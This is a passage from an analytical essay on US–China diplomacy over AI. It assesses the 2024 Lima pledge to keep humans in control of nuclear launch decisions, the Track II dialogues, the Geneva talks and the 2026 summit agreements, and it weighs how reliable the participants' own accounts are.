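Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Shanahan told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the Track II level.

The dates partly support him. In the spring of 2024, at least six months before Lima, Brookings wrote that the American and Chinese teams already shared the view that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence who led the American team, later said the team was proud that the two presidents had endorsed the principle.

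But officials were discussing the matter too. Biden and Xi approved government talks on AI in November 2023, and about nine officials from each side met in Geneva the following May. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they talked for seven hours and stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats the Lima agreement as the most significant result of those talks and the contacts that followed. Thornton also traces the agreement to talks between the two governments, which both entered because they wanted to avoid a war.

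GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* gives a less harmonious account, in which China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. It also notes that the Biden administration had put its own prohibition in a national security memo a month before Lima. The Americans were therefore asking Xi to match a rule they had already adopted.

The experts probably helped by showing that the principle was acceptable to well-connected people in both countries. "Only possible" is a much stronger claim, and would need evidence from the officials who wrote the statement, especially the Chinese ones. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, went further, attributing the progress on nuclear weapons to the publication of a common glossary. But the first glossary terms appeared less than three months before Lima, well after the two teams had agreed on the principle.

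Beran's own example of a route from Track II to policy is better documented, because she was in government at the time. China cut off military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials used unofficial meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. They then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to restart the talks.

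The Lima agreement is also weak evidence of how each country sees the other. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf, so even a hostile government could sign. The agreement included no way to check compliance. Thornton thinks the two militaries would have to tell each other much more about how they use AI in their nuclear forces before the pledge could "match reality".

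### The official talks and the leaders' meetings of 2026

The first official US–China dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in 2024, and no second followed under Biden. Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve. Their public accounts support his view. The Americans said they had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese said they had protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Each government told its own public that it had confronted the other over its conduct.

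Trump and Xi agreed to renew the AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had announced few details. But they had hinted at different aims. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover far more, including what the two governments do themselves.

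Before the September summit, officials discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". This description tells us little, since the White House had also called the Geneva talks "candid and constructive". The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published as the leaders prepared to meet, advised readers to expect little because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models. The summit did lead to a US announcement, reported by Axios that month, of a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The channel would address Xiao's fear that one country might mistake the other's malfunction for an attack.

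The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account included a statement that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear pledge, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement included it.

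The leaders dealt with accidents, outsiders and human control. They could agree on these without settling whether either country was trying to dominate. None of these accounts describes an agreement to slow AI development, or any discussion of why each government finds the other's AI plans threatening.

### Who attends and who reports the results

The people at these meetings are mostly scholars, former officials and retired officers, though some dialogues also include people from industry. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of private talks that included company experts as well as academics. People who think the other country cannot be persuaded are unlikely to attend, so the participants' views are probably milder than those of the officials they hope to influence.

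The participants are also not equally free to speak, since the Chinese participants risk more by departing from the official line. Before saying anything about AGI, Lu stressed that he was giving only a personal view. Privacy helps, and Sacks said that people were more candid when they did not have to produce a public consensus. But privacy also prevents outsiders from checking what participants say they learned.

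Some Americans want the talks for reasons that would not reassure Beijing. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue let the United States see where Chinese AI was going and where it was weak. Without it, she asked, how could Americans understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"? Chu was talking about official dialogue, but unofficial talks raise the same worry. *Topics for track IIs*, by Guest and Williams, warns that participants might accidentally reveal how capable their country's systems are, or spread knowledge of how to build dangerous ones.

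No US–China dialogue on AI seems to have set out to compare the two sides' perceptions systematically, as Kenneth Lieberthal and Wang Jisi did for the whole relationship in 2012. The paired essays of May 2026 come closest, but they discuss an approaching summit and do not respond to each other. None of the dialogues seems to have published an outside evaluation or recorded what participants believed before joining.

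The favourable reports come from organisers, participants and a funder, all of whom want the talks to continue. They had less reason to admit failures, so those admissions are more convincing. Xiao believed the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had met its original aims, but conceded that tension between the governments had limited its progress and that each new round of sanctions made the next meeting harder.
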